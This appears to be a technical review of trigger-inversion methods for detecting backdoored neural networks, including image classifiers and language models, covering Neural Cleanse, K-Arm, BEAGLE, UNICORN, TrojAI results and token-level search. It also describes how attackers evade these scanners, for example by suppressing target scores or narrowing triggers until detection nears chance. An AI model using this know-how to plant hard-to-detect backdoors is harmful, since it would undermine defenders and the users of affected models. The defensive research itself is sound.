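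The new method made more difference on four models backdoored with WaNet, an attack that uses a slight warp of the whole picture as its trigger. Neural Cleanse missed all four, with anomaly indices of 1.03 to 1.74, while the new method caught them all, with indices of 2.25 to 3.15. Neither method can represent a warp, so the new one must have found a substitute. Tao and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to respond to simple features of warped pictures, such as curly lines. Their table has no clean models, so it does not show how many false alarms the smaller triggers would cause.

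A faster version of the method replaces the smooth function s inside the classifier's input with a straight line clipped at both ends. This worked as well for natural triggers, but planted ones required the smooth function. Tao and colleagues speculate that backdoored models are more nonlinear. The clipping may also be a cause, since a pixel that reaches "no change" then gets no gradient from the classifier to move it away again.

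### Why early trigger sizes mislead

Some backdoors work only on images from one class, so a scanner has to try every pair of source and target classes instead of every label. With 23 labels there are 506 pairs, and Shen and colleagues report that Neural Cleanse could not finish scanning such a model in 15 hours. Wang and colleagues had suggested saving time by running about ten steps for each label and continuing only with the labels that have the smallest triggers.

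Picking the label with the smallest trigger after a short search often misses the backdoor's true target. On one backdoored model with 14 labels, the target's trigger was still larger than most of the others after ten steps. Shen and colleagues then sampled 100 backdoored models from each of the first four TrojAI rounds. After a short search on every label, the true target had the smallest trigger in only 60–70% of models, but this share rose to about 90% as the search continued. Triggers for clean labels can shrink quickly at first and then stall, while the target's trigger keeps shrinking.

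K-Arm, the method of Shen and colleagues, divides the computation among labels as it learns more about them. The name comes from the bandit problem, in which a gambler must divide a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each label, or pair of labels, is one machine. If $S_1$ is the size of its first working trigger, S the current size and T the time spent on it so far, its score is

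$$A = \frac{S_1 - S}{T} + \frac{10^5}{S}.$$

The paper prints the first term with the opposite sign, which would favour labels that make the least progress and contradicts its explanation. With the sign corrected, if one label's trigger has shrunk from 3,000 to 1,000 in 20 units of time and another's from 1,200 to 800, their scores are 100 + 100 = 200 and 20 + 125 = 145. K-Arm continues with the first label, although its trigger is larger. About 30% of the time it picks a label at random, so a label that starts poorly can still be chosen later.

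In round 1 of TrojAI, K-Arm classified 90% of models correctly and Neural Cleanse 72%, and K-Arm took less than half as long. Neural Cleanse searches every label to the end, including clean ones. Shen and colleagues explain that searching hard on clean labels turns up small natural patterns that cause false alarms. More optimisation can therefore make a detector less accurate, even though a fuller search should miss fewer triggers.

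To save time, K-Arm can first drop any label that rarely scores high on clean images, because planting a backdoor tends to raise the target label's score even on those images. In rounds 2 to 4, this cut the average scanning time from about 1,770 seconds to 140 and lowered accuracy by one point. An attacker who knows about this filter can suppress the target's score during training. In a test on ten CIFAR-10 models, strong suppression reduced K-Arm's detection accuracy from 100% to 40%, but it also reduced the models' accuracy on clean images from 80% to 65.5%.

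### Natural triggers as competing solutions

Tao and colleagues describe a face-recognition dataset in which one person always wears the same unusual glasses, which may become a natural trigger for that person's label. The loss doesn't separate such a pattern from a planted one, since both are small and produce the target label. In a clean TrojAI model that classified artificial traffic signs, K-Arm found a small pattern that made the model classify one sign as another. The pattern resembled the symbol at the centre of the second sign. Neural Cleanse also reported this model as backdoored.

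Shen and colleagues distinguish planted triggers from patterns that work because two signs look alike by searching in both directions. If signs A and B look alike, one small pattern turns A into B and another turns B into A. A planted backdoor usually works in only one direction. K-Arm therefore divides the score for A to B by the score for B to A, and a high ratio suggests a planted trigger. In rounds 2 to 4, this raised accuracy from 75–80% to 89–91%, a much larger gain than the 2% from a better optimiser. An attacker could probably defeat the check by planting a backdoor in each direction.

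*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US government research programme behind TrojAI, describes another check, Ex-Ray, which examines activations inside the network. Ex-Ray finds the smallest set of neurons for which swapping activations between images of two classes also swaps their predicted labels. It then finds the corresponding set for images of the first class and the same images with the suspected trigger. If the two sets largely overlap, the trigger only adds features that normally distinguish the classes, so Ex-Ray treats it as natural. Adding Ex-Ray to Neural Cleanse improved Neural Cleanse's accuracy by 25%.

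A high success rate alone doesn't show that a model has a backdoor. Reese and colleagues report that, in models that locate objects in a picture, patches for clean models can succeed more than half of the time. The triggers recovered from backdoored models often succeed only 50–70% of the time, partly because attackers can train a backdoor to respond only to the exact trigger. ODSCAN, the scanner for these models, therefore also compares how confident the model is in its answers.

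Whether a natural trigger counts as a wrong result depends on what the defender wants to know. Shen and colleagues argue that natural features will always cause some errors and that these should not count against a model. Reese and colleagues note that an attacker may be able to exploit a natural trigger just like a planted one. Reporting a natural trigger as a backdoor is a false alarm if the defender is deciding whether to trust a supplier, but the trigger is a real weakness if the defender is deciding whether the model is safe to use.

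### Triggers that no pixel mask can express

At each pixel, a mask and pattern apply the same straight-line function to every image. Its slope is 1 − m, where m is the mask's value at that pixel, so the slope is always between 0 and 1. A filter that raises contrast, such as x′ = 1.2x − 0.1, has a slope of 1.2, so no mask can produce it.

A mask can express a filter that fades the picture, x′ = 0.8x + 0.2, as a white pattern with m = 0.2 at every pixel. But on a 224-by-224 image the mask's values add up to about 10,000, and K-Arm counts a TrojAI model as backdoored only if it finds a trigger with a total below 300. A mask can't express WaNet's warp at all, because each new pixel value also depends on neighbouring pixels.

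Cheng, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *BEAGLE*, measured how much this reduces detection accuracy. For each kind of trigger, they tested scanners on 20 backdoored models and 20 clean ones, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The last column shows results for scanners that their method, BEAGLE, adapted to each kind of trigger.

| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | BEAGLE's scanners |
|---|---|---|
| Patch that works on all classes | 88% | 98% |
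| Patch that works on one class | 53% | 90% |
| Nashville colour filter | 55% | 93% |
| Toaster colour filter | 45% | 88% |
| WaNet warp | 65% | 95% |

With 40 models, chance alone shifts each figure by about 8 points, so Neural Cleanse did little better than guessing in the last four rows. It was at a disadvantage on the one-class patch because it searched for a pattern that works on every class.

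Cheng and colleagues explain the other failures by picturing a loss landscape with two low regions. The large one contains ordinary images of the target class, and the small, isolated one contains images with the trigger. From a clean image, gradient descent moves towards the large region, so the search picks up natural features of the target class. The landscape is an illustration that they did not measure, but it fits their example of a WaNet model trained on ImageNet, for which Neural Cleanse returned a pattern so large that it did not stand out from natural features. The small region is even smaller if the trigger has a small effective radius, meaning that a slight change to the trigger stops it from working.

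BEAGLE requires a few images from a real attack, ten per model in the main experiments. It splits each one into a clean image and a trigger, using a generative model of natural images to fill in the part the trigger hid. It describes the trigger either as a mask and pattern or as a transformation in which each new pixel is a weighted sum of the old pixel and its eight neighbours, plus a constant. It then estimates the typical size, position and colour of the recovered triggers or, for transformations, the typical weights. Finally, it adds a penalty to the loss so that the search on other models favours triggers of the same kind.

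The scanners in the table used examples from only three backdoored models for each kind of trigger. Stamping the recovered triggers directly onto images for a new model gave only 55–83% accuracy, because each model had its own version of the trigger. The gain therefore comes from knowing what kind of pattern to look for. A defender doesn't have this information for a kind of trigger that nobody has caught yet.

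A more general approach is to learn the kind of trigger during the search, as Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, do. They keep the mask and pattern but apply them in a different representation of the image:

$$x' = \phi^{-1}\big((1-m)\,\phi(x) + m\,p\big).$$

The function φ translates the image into a form in which the trigger is a small fixed pattern, and $\phi^{-1}$ translates the result back. If φ leaves the image unchanged, the formula is the same as Neural Cleanse's. UNICORN represents φ and its inverse with two neural networks and optimises them together with m and p.

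So much freedom would let the search turn any image into a convincing member of the target class. UNICORN therefore adds four constraints:

- Translating an image there and back must nearly reproduce it.
- The mask may cover at most 10% of the new representation.
- The altered image must stay visually similar to the original.
- The trigger's internal effect must override everything else in the image.

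UNICORN imposes the last constraint by taking about 10% of the activations in a late layer from an image with the trigger and the rest from a different, clean image. The network must still output the target label. This reflects how a successful backdoor works, since a planted trigger has to produce the target label whatever else the image contains.

On one CIFAR-10 network, four methods that use pixel masks, including Neural Cleanse and K-Arm, recovered triggers that worked on 87–95% of new images when the attack had changed pixels directly. Their triggers worked on 49–74% of images when the attack was a colour filter, WaNet or a reduction in the number of colour levels. UNICORN's triggers worked on at least 94% of images for every attack.

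UNICORN's constraint on activations reflects a correct assumption about how backdoors behave. Removing it lowered the average success rate on another network from 94.25% to 64.56%. A constraint only rules solutions out, so it can't improve the best loss available on the images used for the search. Removing it must therefore have led the optimiser to worse solutions, or to ones that fitted those few images (ten per class) but failed on new ones.

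A high success rate doesn't prove that UNICORN found the planted trigger. By training two networks and a pattern, UNICORN might also find a transformation that works on a clean model, and success rates measured only on backdoored models can't show how often that happens.

### The TrojAI record

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as models grew larger. They report its results for 17 rounds as AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 50%. The table shows the best result among the teams they list.

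| Rounds | Best AUC |
|---|---|
| Image classification, 2020–2021 (four rounds) | 91–93% |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 86% |
| Text tasks, 2021–2022 (five rounds) | 92–95% |
| Object detection, 2022–2023 (two rounds) | 93–96% |
| Game-playing agents, 2023 (two rounds) | 100% |
| Android app files, 2023 | 99% |
| Network traffic, 2024 | 71% |
| Large language models, 2024 | 100% |

The perfect scores are weak evidence about how well the search for triggers works. Reese and colleagues' detector for game-playing agents measures how sensitive an agent's decisions are to small changes in ordinary observations, then passes the results to a classifier trained on known examples. They say it does not explicitly invert a trigger. For language models, one team looked for the reply that the attacker had planted, and another looked for text that the model had memorised unusually well.

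Results also varied widely between teams working on the same models. In three of the early image rounds, Purdue University's inversion methods, which included K-Arm, scored 90–92%, while Indiana University's scored 61–71%. An AUC near 90% therefore reflects a well-tuned method, and a defender who applies inversion to an unfamiliar model may do much worse.

The competition also gave defenders more help than they would usually have. Organisers supplied hundreds of models for each round and revealed which had backdoors. According to Cheng and colleagues, the organisers also announced details of the attacks in advance, such as the type of trigger and its range of sizes. Some detectors relied heavily on the labelled models. TopoTrigger, for example, generates several different candidate triggers for each model, favours those with few separate pieces, and uses a trained classifier to decide whether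 the model has a backdoor. Its accuracy grew by about 10% for every tenfold increase in the number of training models.

Reese and colleagues list the remaining weaknesses of inversion. It assumes a small, consistent trigger, can work less well when several triggers lead to the same label, and often takes a lot of computation and careful tuning. In one object-detection round, older scanners averaged 50 hours per model, when the limit was ten minutes. ODSCAN met the limit by first searching briefly over all the boxes where the model might detect an object, then concentrating on the boxes with the strongest response.

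## Why are triggers that tolerate little change hard to find?

If a backdoor responds only to an almost exact copy of its trigger, few patterns activate it, and the loss may hardly change as gradient descent approaches one of them. Ordinary backdoors tolerate much more change. Zhu and colleagues found that these backdoors often withstand more noise on the trigger than the classifier withstands on the features it uses for its normal task. They argue that this tolerance is why trigger inversion works so well.

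They measure tolerance with the trigger effective radius. For an image x′ that already carries the trigger, the radius is the length of the smallest change e to the trigger's pixels that alters the model's answer:

$$r(x') = \min\{\|e\| : e_i = 0 \text{ outside the trigger},\ \mathrm{label}(x'+e)\ne \mathrm{label}(x')\}.$$

The radius of the backdoor is the average of r(x′) over many images. Zhu and colleagues estimate it with L-BFGS, an optimiser that approximates the curvature of the loss from past gradients. Estimating r(x′) requires searching for an adversarial example, so the estimate is too large if L-BFGS does not find the smallest change.

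Suppose the trigger is a block of nine white pixels, each with the value 1. If the model outputs the target label whenever the nine values add up to more than 6, the smallest change that breaks the trigger lowers every pixel by a third, which gives a radius of 1. If the total has to exceed 8.7, lowering every pixel by 0.033 is enough, and the radius is 0.1. Both backdoors work every time with the exact trigger, so we can't infer the radius from the attack success rate. If we fill the nine pixels with random brightness values, about 4% of the patterns activate the backdoor with the threshold of 6, but only one in 18 billion activates the one with the threshold of 8.7.

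### Starting points and step size

If the model is confident at the trigger, a small radius means that its output must change quickly nearby. Suppose there are two labels and the target label's probability is about 1 at the trigger. That probability must fall to 0.5 within the radius, so its average slope is at least 0.5 for a radius of 1 and at least 5 for a radius of 0.1. If the probability at the trigger were only 0.55, a radius of 0.1 would require an average slope of only 0.5.

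Zhu and colleagues expect that steepness makes the search need more random starts before one lands near the trigger, and smaller steps to avoid jumping over it.

An example with one variable shows why a narrow valley is harder both to land in and to stay in. Let the loss be 1 everywhere between 0 and 1, except in a V-shaped valley that reaches 0 at the trigger and extends a distance w to either side. A random start lands in the valley with probability 2w, which is 40% for w = 0.2 and 4% for w = 0.02. The sides have slope 1/w, so a raw-gradient step with learning rate α has length α/w. The search is sure to stay in the valley only if that length is at most w, which means α can be at most w². This limit is 0.04 for the wide valley and 0.0004 for the narrow one, so a valley ten times narrower requires a learning rate a hundred times smaller. With sign steps, whose length doesn't depend on the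 slope, the rate only has to be ten times smaller.

Small steps slow the rest of the search. If the ground outside the valley slopes towards it with slope 0.1, covering a distance of 0.5 takes 125 steps at α = 0.04 and 12,500 at α = 0.0004. Small steps are also more likely to end the search in the wrong place. On this slope, the larger rate gives steps of 0.004, which can carry the search over a dip 0.002 wide, while the smaller rate gives steps of 0.00004, and the search would settle at the bottom of the dip.

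The share of useful starting points can shrink exponentially as the number of variables grows. In the worst case, the loss is flat except near the trigger, and the search succeeds only if it starts there. Suppose "near" means within a tenth of the radius of the region being searched. The chance that a random start succeeds is then one in ten with one variable, and $0.1^{10}$, or one in 10 billion, with 10 variables.

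Real searches have far more dimensions. On CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse optimises one mask value and three colour values for each of 1,024 pixels, or 4,096 numbers. Even if "near" meant within nine tenths of the search radius, a random start would succeed about once in $10^{187}$ tries. Since Neural Cleanse regularly finds small planted patches, the loss must usually guide it from much further away.

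### How far the slope extends

The radius measures where the label changes, but the loss can start to fall long before that. While the target label's probability is close to zero, the derivative of cross-entropy with respect to that label's logit is close to −1, so the loss is not saturated. A pattern that matches only part of the trigger may raise the target's logit slightly, and the gradient then gives a direction for raising it further before the label changes.

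Two backdoors with the same radius can differ greatly in this respect. Let s be the total brightness of the nine pixels, and let the target's logit exceed its rival's by one of these amounts:

$$10\,(s-8.7)\qquad\text{or}\qquad 10\,\max(s-8.4,\,0)-3.$$

Both formulas give a lead of 3 at the exact trigger, where s = 9, and both leads vanish at s = 8.7. They have the same radius, 0.1, and the same slope at the trigger. With the formula on the left, following the gradient brightens every pixel from any start, so the search finds the trigger. With the formula on the right, the gradient is zero until s exceeds 8.4, and only one random start in 36 million is above that value. A small radius makes the surface steep near the trigger, but it doesn't determine how far from the trigger the slope begins.

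Real models can show either pattern. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) maps the loss around the true trigger for three versions of a backdoored text classifier. In one, most of the gradient information was missing across a large area around the trigger. In the other two, the surrounding gradients could guide a search to the trigger. But in one of those two, the loss at the trigger was still about 5.0, compared with 0.6 in the other, so a defender who reached the trigger would probably not recognise it.

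### What the theorems prove

Zhu and colleagues support their argument with a theorem about functions of one variable made up of straight pieces. The best point lies in a valley, and steps inside the valley are too short to leave it. Outside, they treat the search as a random process that has the same chance p of entering the valley at every step. If the valley takes up a share v of the interval, the chance of being in it after n steps is

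$$1-(1-v)(1-p)^n.$$

The search succeeds within 100 steps 67% of the time when v = 10% and p = 1%, but only 10% of the time when v = 1% and p = 0.1%. These figures come from a corrected version of the paper's formula, which still supports the conclusion that a wider valley is easier to find. The printed version contains the factor $(4-p)^n$, which comes from a mistake in raising a matrix to a power and makes the probability negative.

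Assuming a constant chance p is a more serious weakness, because it implies that the search always reaches the trigger if it runs long enough. Actual gradient descent can settle in another valley and stay there, so the theorem leaves out one of the main dangers the argument is about.

For functions of many variables, Zhu and colleagues use a known result that relies on the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition. In its simplest form, the condition requires that at every point

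$$\tfrac12\|\nabla F\|^2 \ge \mu\,(F-F^*),$$

where F is the loss, $F^*$ is its lowest value and μ is a positive constant. The gradient can then be zero only where the loss is lowest, so there are no worse local optima in which to get stuck. With a step size of 1/L, each step reduces the remaining gap to at most 1 − μ/L times its previous size. If μ/L is 0.1, reducing the gap by a factor of 1,000 takes at most 66 steps. If μ/L is 0.01, it can take 688.

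L limits how quickly the gradient changes from place to place, not how steep the loss is. Zhu and colleagues treat it as a measure of steepness and conclude that descent converges faster when the slope around the trigger is gentler. But making a smooth valley narrower in every direction raises both L and μ and can leave their ratio unchanged. The result predicts slow progress when a valley is much narrower in some directions than in others. For example, a parabolic valley that reaches the same height at a distance of 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another has μ/L = 0.01.

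A deep network's loss has many local optima, so the PL condition can't hold over the whole search. It may hold close to the trigger, but then the result only describes how fast the search finishes once it is near. The evidence for a link between radius and detection is therefore mainly experimental.

### Detection in practice

Zhu and colleagues compared ten existing backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10. For each attack, they trained ten clean and ten backdoored models, then measured the backdoor's radius and the AUC of Neural Cleanse. Backdoors with a larger radius were generally easier to detect, and a linear fit on the radius accounted for 60% of the variation in AUC (r² = 0.60).

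This is moderate evidence. With only ten attacks, the underlying r² could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9, and an AUC of 80% based on ten clean and ten backdoored models has a standard error of about 10 points. The attacks also differ in more than their radius. For example, WaNet warps the image in a way that a pixel mask can't represent, so Neural Cleanse would detect it poorly at any radius.

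A better test keeps the trigger and changes only its radius. Attackers can do this by training a model so that its backdoor responds to a much narrower range of patterns, as Zhu and colleagues did for seven attacks. They tested four gradient-based detectors, including TABOR, another trigger-inversion method. The table shows AUC on CIFAR-10 for the patch trigger from BadNets and the average over all seven attacks.

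| Detector | BadNets, ordinary | BadNets, narrowed | Seven attacks, ordinary | Seven attacks, narrowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 79.9% | 54.7% | 70.5% | 55.0% |
| TABOR | 84.0% | 56.1% | 69.9% | 56.6% |
| K-Arm | 85.3% | 60.1% | 75.6% | 62.9% |
| Tao and colleagues' method | 91.8% | 80.2% | 81.7% | 69.7% |

Narrowing the trigger reduced Neural Cleanse's performance almost to chance. Tao and colleagues' method, which replaces the mask and pattern with variables that are easier to optimise, lost about 12 points but still detected many of the models. So even when the trigger is narrow, the way a search represents it greatly affects detection.

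These results come from one type of network, VGG-16. On three other types, Zhu and colleagues report AUCs of 53.5–54.1% for Neural Cleanse on the narrowed BadNets trigger and 79.5–79.9% for Tao and colleagues' method. The figures agree surprisingly closely for a small experiment, since the paper lists only two backdoored and two clean models for each combination of attack, dataset and network type. An AUC based on two models of each kind can only be a multiple of 12.5%, so the reported figures must come from more models or from repeated searches. The size of the drop is more convincing than the exact percentages.

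A trigger with a small radius can still survive JPEG compression about as well as an ordinary one. In a test on another type of network, the ordinary BadNets trigger worked on 71.4% of images after mild compression, and the narrowed one worked on 69.4%. Under the strongest compression, the figures were 39.2% and 42.5%. The radius depends on the most damaging small change to the trigger, which compression rarely produces.

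A useful trigger can also be only so narrow. If it tolerates less noise than the image's normal features do, a defender can add an intermediate amount of noise to every input, which disables the trigger without changing the model's ordinary predictions. The defender doesn't have to find the trigger to do this.

### Smaller steps did not help

Overshooting is probably not the main obstacle, because narrowed triggers remained hard to detect at low learning rates. Zhu and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on the narrowed BadNets models with plain SGD, Adam and a second-order method, using five learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.002. The usual range is 0.001 to 0.005. Even at 0.0001, AUC was only about 55%. In a separate test, gradually lowering the rate by up to half during the search made no significant difference.

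This suggests that overshooting is not the main reason the searches failed. They may never have come close enough to the trigger to overshoot it. But a search with a low learning rate can also fail because it runs out of steps. Adam moves each variable by roughly the learning rate per step, so at a rate of 0.0001 it needs about 10,000 steps to move a variable by 1. A fair test would give the slower searches proportionally more steps. It would also vary the number of random starts, which is the most direct way to check whether narrow triggers are hard to find because few starting points lead to them.

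### Did the optimiser miss the trigger, or did natural triggers score as well?

Zhu and colleagues took three measurements that help to separate these two explanations for the low AUCs.

They compared the recovered pattern's area with the planted trigger's. They also tried the recovered pattern on a clean model, where a high success rate suggests that the pattern is a natural trigger. Finally, they retrained the backdoored model on correctly labeled images that carried the recovered pattern. If this disables the planted trigger, the recovered pattern must have activated something related to the backdoor. The table gives the results for BadNets on CIFAR-10.

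| Measurement | Neural Cleanse, ordinary | Neural Cleanse, narrowed | Tao and colleagues, ordinary | Tao and colleagues, narrowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with planted trigger (1 = identical area) | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Success of recovered pattern on a clean model | 0.05% | 88.8% | 0.07% | 12.2% |
| Fall in planted trigger's success after retraining, in points | 80.1 | 2.2 | 96.2 | 58.6 |

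On the narrowed models, Neural Cleanse clearly returned natural triggers. Its patterns missed the planted pixels, worked on a clean model and were of almost no use for removing the backdoor. (The paper's row for another attack repeats four of the BadNets success rates exactly, which looks like a copying error. Three further narrowed attacks gave 88–89% in the same test, so the conclusion doesn't depend on that row.)

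The exact planted trigger still works on a narrowed model and is no larger than before. If the natural triggers that Neural Cleanse returned were larger than the planted one, the optimiser failed to find a better solution that existed.

However, narrowing the backdoor also removes solutions smaller than the planted trigger. On a black background, the tolerant nine-pixel backdoor responds to a white pattern with a total mask value just above 6, while the narrow one needs more than 8.7. A natural trigger with a total of 8 would therefore be larger than the smallest pattern that activates the tolerant backdoor, but smaller than any that activates the narrow one, so even a perfect optimiser would return the natural trigger in the narrow model. Deciding between the explanations would require comparing the objective's value at the planted trigger with its value at the pattern the search returned.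 Zhu and colleagues do not report that comparison.

The results for Tao and colleagues' method suggest that the failure is at least partly the optimiser's. The patterns it found hardly overlapped with the narrowed trigger and mostly failed on a clean model, yet retraining on them reduced the planted trigger's success rate by 58.6 points. The method seems to have found substitutes that depend on the backdoor without copying the trigger. The narrowed models' gradients therefore still contained information about the backdoor that Neural Cleanse failed to use.

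### How many queries does it take to find any working trigger?

A defender who can only submit images and read the predicted labels has no gradients to follow. In *What Response Marginals Miss*, Hwang and Seok (2026) study the fewest queries that any search would need in this situation. The search succeeds if it finds any pattern whose attack success rate reaches a chosen threshold, even if that pattern is not the planted trigger.

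Random guessing provides a baseline. If a share ρ of the candidate patterns works, it is enough to test about

$$\frac{1}{\rho}\log\frac{2}{\delta}$$

random candidates to keep the chance of failure below δ, provided that each candidate is tested on enough images. With δ at 5%, this is 89 candidates for the tolerant nine-pixel backdoor and 68 billion for the narrow one.

An adaptive search can do better by using each answer to choose the next query. Hwang and Seok prove that the candidates' success rates do not determine the size of this improvement. Their theorem assumes that the defender has unlimited computation and knows the target label, every candidate trigger and a list of H possible models that includes the one under inspection. Each query applies a different candidate trigger to the same image.

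They construct two families of models. In both, each model has exactly one working trigger, and the success rate of every candidate on every model is the same in the two families. Each query also returns each label equally often in both families if the model is drawn at random. Yet the number of queries needed to guarantee success grows with the logarithm of H in one family and in proportion to H in the other:

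| Possible models (H) | Easy family: log₂(2H/3) | Hard family: H/3 − 1 | Only "target" or "not target" visible: H − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 4 | 7 | 23 |
| 48 | 5 | 15 | 47 |
| 3,072 | 11 | 1,023 | 3,071 |

The difference comes from the labels the model returns when a trigger fails. In the easy family, each well-chosen query halves the set of remaining models, while in the hard family an unlucky answer rules out only one. If the defender can see only whether the answer was the target label, a failed query rules out only one model in either family. Allowing a fixed chance of failure reduces the number of queries needed but doesn't change how that number grows.

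Hwang and Seok also trained CIFAR-10 networks to behave like both families, with H at 12, 24 and 48. All 6,048 responses matched the theory, and every network kept at least 94.5% accuracy on clean images. So real networks can have these properties, but these networks were trained to have them, and ordinary backdoors may resemble neither family. A real defender also has a harder task, because they have no complete list of possible models. But a defender with the model's weights can compute gradients, which carry much more information than a label, so the theorem does not limit the trigger inversion methods in the earlier tables.

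In a separate experiment that bears more directly on narrow triggers, Hwang and Seok searched for patterns of white pixels in an 8-by-8 region. The search changed one pixel at a time and used earlier results to predict which change would help. Testing a pattern took 96 queries, so a budget of 32,768 queries allowed 341 patterns. The search found a pattern that worked on at least 90% of images in 87–89% of trials on ordinary BadNets models, but in only about 8% of trials on narrowed ones. It never succeeded on another kind of backdoor designed not to respond to near copies of its trigger.

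Hwang and Seok developed the search on the same models they tested, so the success rates may not carry over to other models. The search has no learning rate and follows no gradient, so it can't have failed by overshooting a steep valley. It more likely failed because few patterns activate a narrow trigger, and partial matches give little sign that the search is getting closer.

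## How is the search done when the trigger is text?

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. It converts each token to a vector, called an embedding, and does all its later computation on these vectors. Backpropagation gives the gradient of the loss with respect to an embedding, just as it does for a pixel. But unlike a pixel, which can take almost any value, an embedding must be one of a fixed set of vectors to correspond to a token, and a gradient step almost always produces a vector outside that set.

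Rounding to the nearest token doesn't solve the problem. If the nearest other token is at distance 1 and each step has length 0.1, rounding after every step returns the search to where it started. If the search rounds only at the end, it may reach a vector that has a very low loss but no useful token nearby. A model learns during training how to respond to the vectors of real tokens, but its behaviour between them is largely undefined. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, found that an unrestricted search over mixtures of word vectors reached extremely small losses on both backdoored and clean models, which caused many false alarms.

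Testing every sequence would take too long. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) works with about 30,000 possible tokens, which gives 27 trillion three-token sequences. Testing them all at a thousand per second would take more than 850 years. Some newer models have 150,000 tokens, and so more than 3 quadrillion such sequences.

### Estimating the effect of a swap

The gradient can still help to choose between real tokens. Let $e_t$ be the embedding of the current token, $e_w$ the embedding of a possible replacement and $\nabla L$ the gradient of the loss at $e_t$. If the loss were a straight line between the two, the swap would change it by

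$$(e_w-e_t)^\top\,\nabla L,$$

the change in embedding multiplied by the gradient. One backward pass gives $\nabla L$, and a single matrix multiplication then scores every token on the list. The search takes the token with the most negative score.

The estimate can be badly wrong because the gradient describes the loss only close to $e_t$, and another token's embedding may be far away. For example, if each embedding is a single number, the loss is $(e-1)^2$ and the current token is at 0, then the loss there is 1 and the slope is −2. Swapping to a token at 1 has an estimated change of −2 and lowers the loss by 1. Swapping to a token at 4 has an estimated change of −8 but raises the loss by 8.

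A safer search uses the estimate only to draw up a shortlist, then runs the model on each candidate to measure the actual loss. *Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of choosing swaps when a model has several triggers. The greedy version updates each trigger separately. The beam search makes a shortlist for each trigger and keeps several of the best combinations at every stage, so that an early mistake doesn't determine the final result.

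They tested both on general-purpose language models that a customer would later adapt to a task such as sentiment classification. In each model, the attacker had planted six triggers, each linked to a fixed output vector, so the search needed no target label. It looked for tokens that move the model's output far from normal and to the same point for every text. The table averages results over three attacks after five rounds of search.

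| Search | Single-token triggers found | Whole-word triggers found | Time per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 92% | 67% | about 8 minutes |
| Beam | 99.6% | 82% | about 50 minutes |

Whole words are harder to search for because the model splits a rare word into several tokens. "Pulchritude", for example, becomes "pu", "lch", "rit" and "ude", and swapping one piece at a time would mostly produce nonsense. Zhao and colleagues therefore choose from a dictionary of 7,000 complete words, so the search can't find a trigger word outside it. Each backdoored model has six triggers, and a defender needs to find only one to flag the model. A single round of beam search found at least one in 435 of 436 backdoored models. The search would have far fewer chances to succeed on a model with only one trigger.

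Swaps can also lead to natural triggers. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models for Secure Code Understanding*, searched for triggers in models that check computer programs for defects. When they inserted candidates where the model's answer was sensitive to small changes, the search tended to find patterns unrelated to the backdoor, so they moved the candidates to variable and function names that had little effect on the answer. They also shortened the list of 50,265 tokens by removing those an attacker couldn't plausibly use in a name. After they retrained the defect detectors to ignore the recovered triggers, the average success rate of one attack fell from 99.76% to 2.64%.

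### Dynamic bound-scaling

Shen and colleagues, the group behind K-Arm, replace the choice of a token with a mixture of all 30,522 tokens on their model's list. Each position in the trigger has a score $w_j$ for every token j, and the search turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$\alpha_j=\frac{\exp(w_j/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(w_k/\tau)}.$$

The model receives the weighted average of the embeddings, $\sum_j \alpha_j e_j$. This average changes smoothly with the scores, so gradient descent can adjust the scores.

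The temperature τ controls how evenly the mixture spreads across tokens, and a low temperature forces it towards a single real token. With scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three tokens, the weights are 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 at τ = 2, but 0.98, 0.02 and 0.0003 at τ = 0.25. With the full list, a token gets 99% of the weight at τ = 1 only if its score is about 15 higher than all the others, but at τ = 0.1 a lead of 1.5 is enough.

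Starting at a low temperature works badly. The gradient for a token's score contains the factor $\alpha_j/\tau$, which for the third token in the example is about 70 times smaller at τ = 0.25 than at τ = 2. Once one token has nearly all the weight, the others get almost no gradient, so the search stays with whichever token gained the most weight early. At a high temperature the loss is smooth, but many mixtures that match no real token also have a low loss.

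The method moves between the two extremes:

1. Run gradient descent on the scores for a fixed number of passes, then check the loss.
2. If the loss is below a set bound, halve the temperature and continue from the same scores.
3. If the loss is above the bound, multiply the temperature by five, up to a maximum of 2, and add random noise to every score.
4. Save the trigger whenever every position has settled on one token and the loss is still below the bound.

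Three successful checks lower the temperature τ from 1 to 0.125. A failed check then raises it to 0.625, and a second failure raises it to the maximum of 2. The higher temperature spreads weight back over other tokens, and the noise moves the search away from where it got stuck.

Backtracking relies on recognising a local optimum, which is impossible in most optimisation problems. It is possible here because the attacker has trained the model to give the target label whenever the trigger is present, so the loss at the trigger must be very small. This loss is the same at every temperature τ, because a mixture with all its weight on one token doesn't depend on τ. If the search settles on a token with a large loss, that token can't be the planted trigger.

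This was a clear advance in 2022. Shen and colleagues tested it on more than 1,500 small language models from the TrojAI competition, about half of them backdoored, using 20 clean texts per model. The table gives the share of models each method classified correctly on the test sets, with time per model in brackets.

| Method | Sentiment | Names in text | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic bound-scaling | 95% (202 s) | 92% (599 s) | 91% (532 s) |
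| First-order swaps (UAT) | 85% (251 s) | 90% (718 s) | 78% (613 s) |
| Mixture without backtracking (ASCC) | 77% (209 s) | 69% (640 s) | 70% (563 s) |
| Genetic algorithm | 80% (1,736 s) | 64% (3,720 s) | 67% (4,310 s) |

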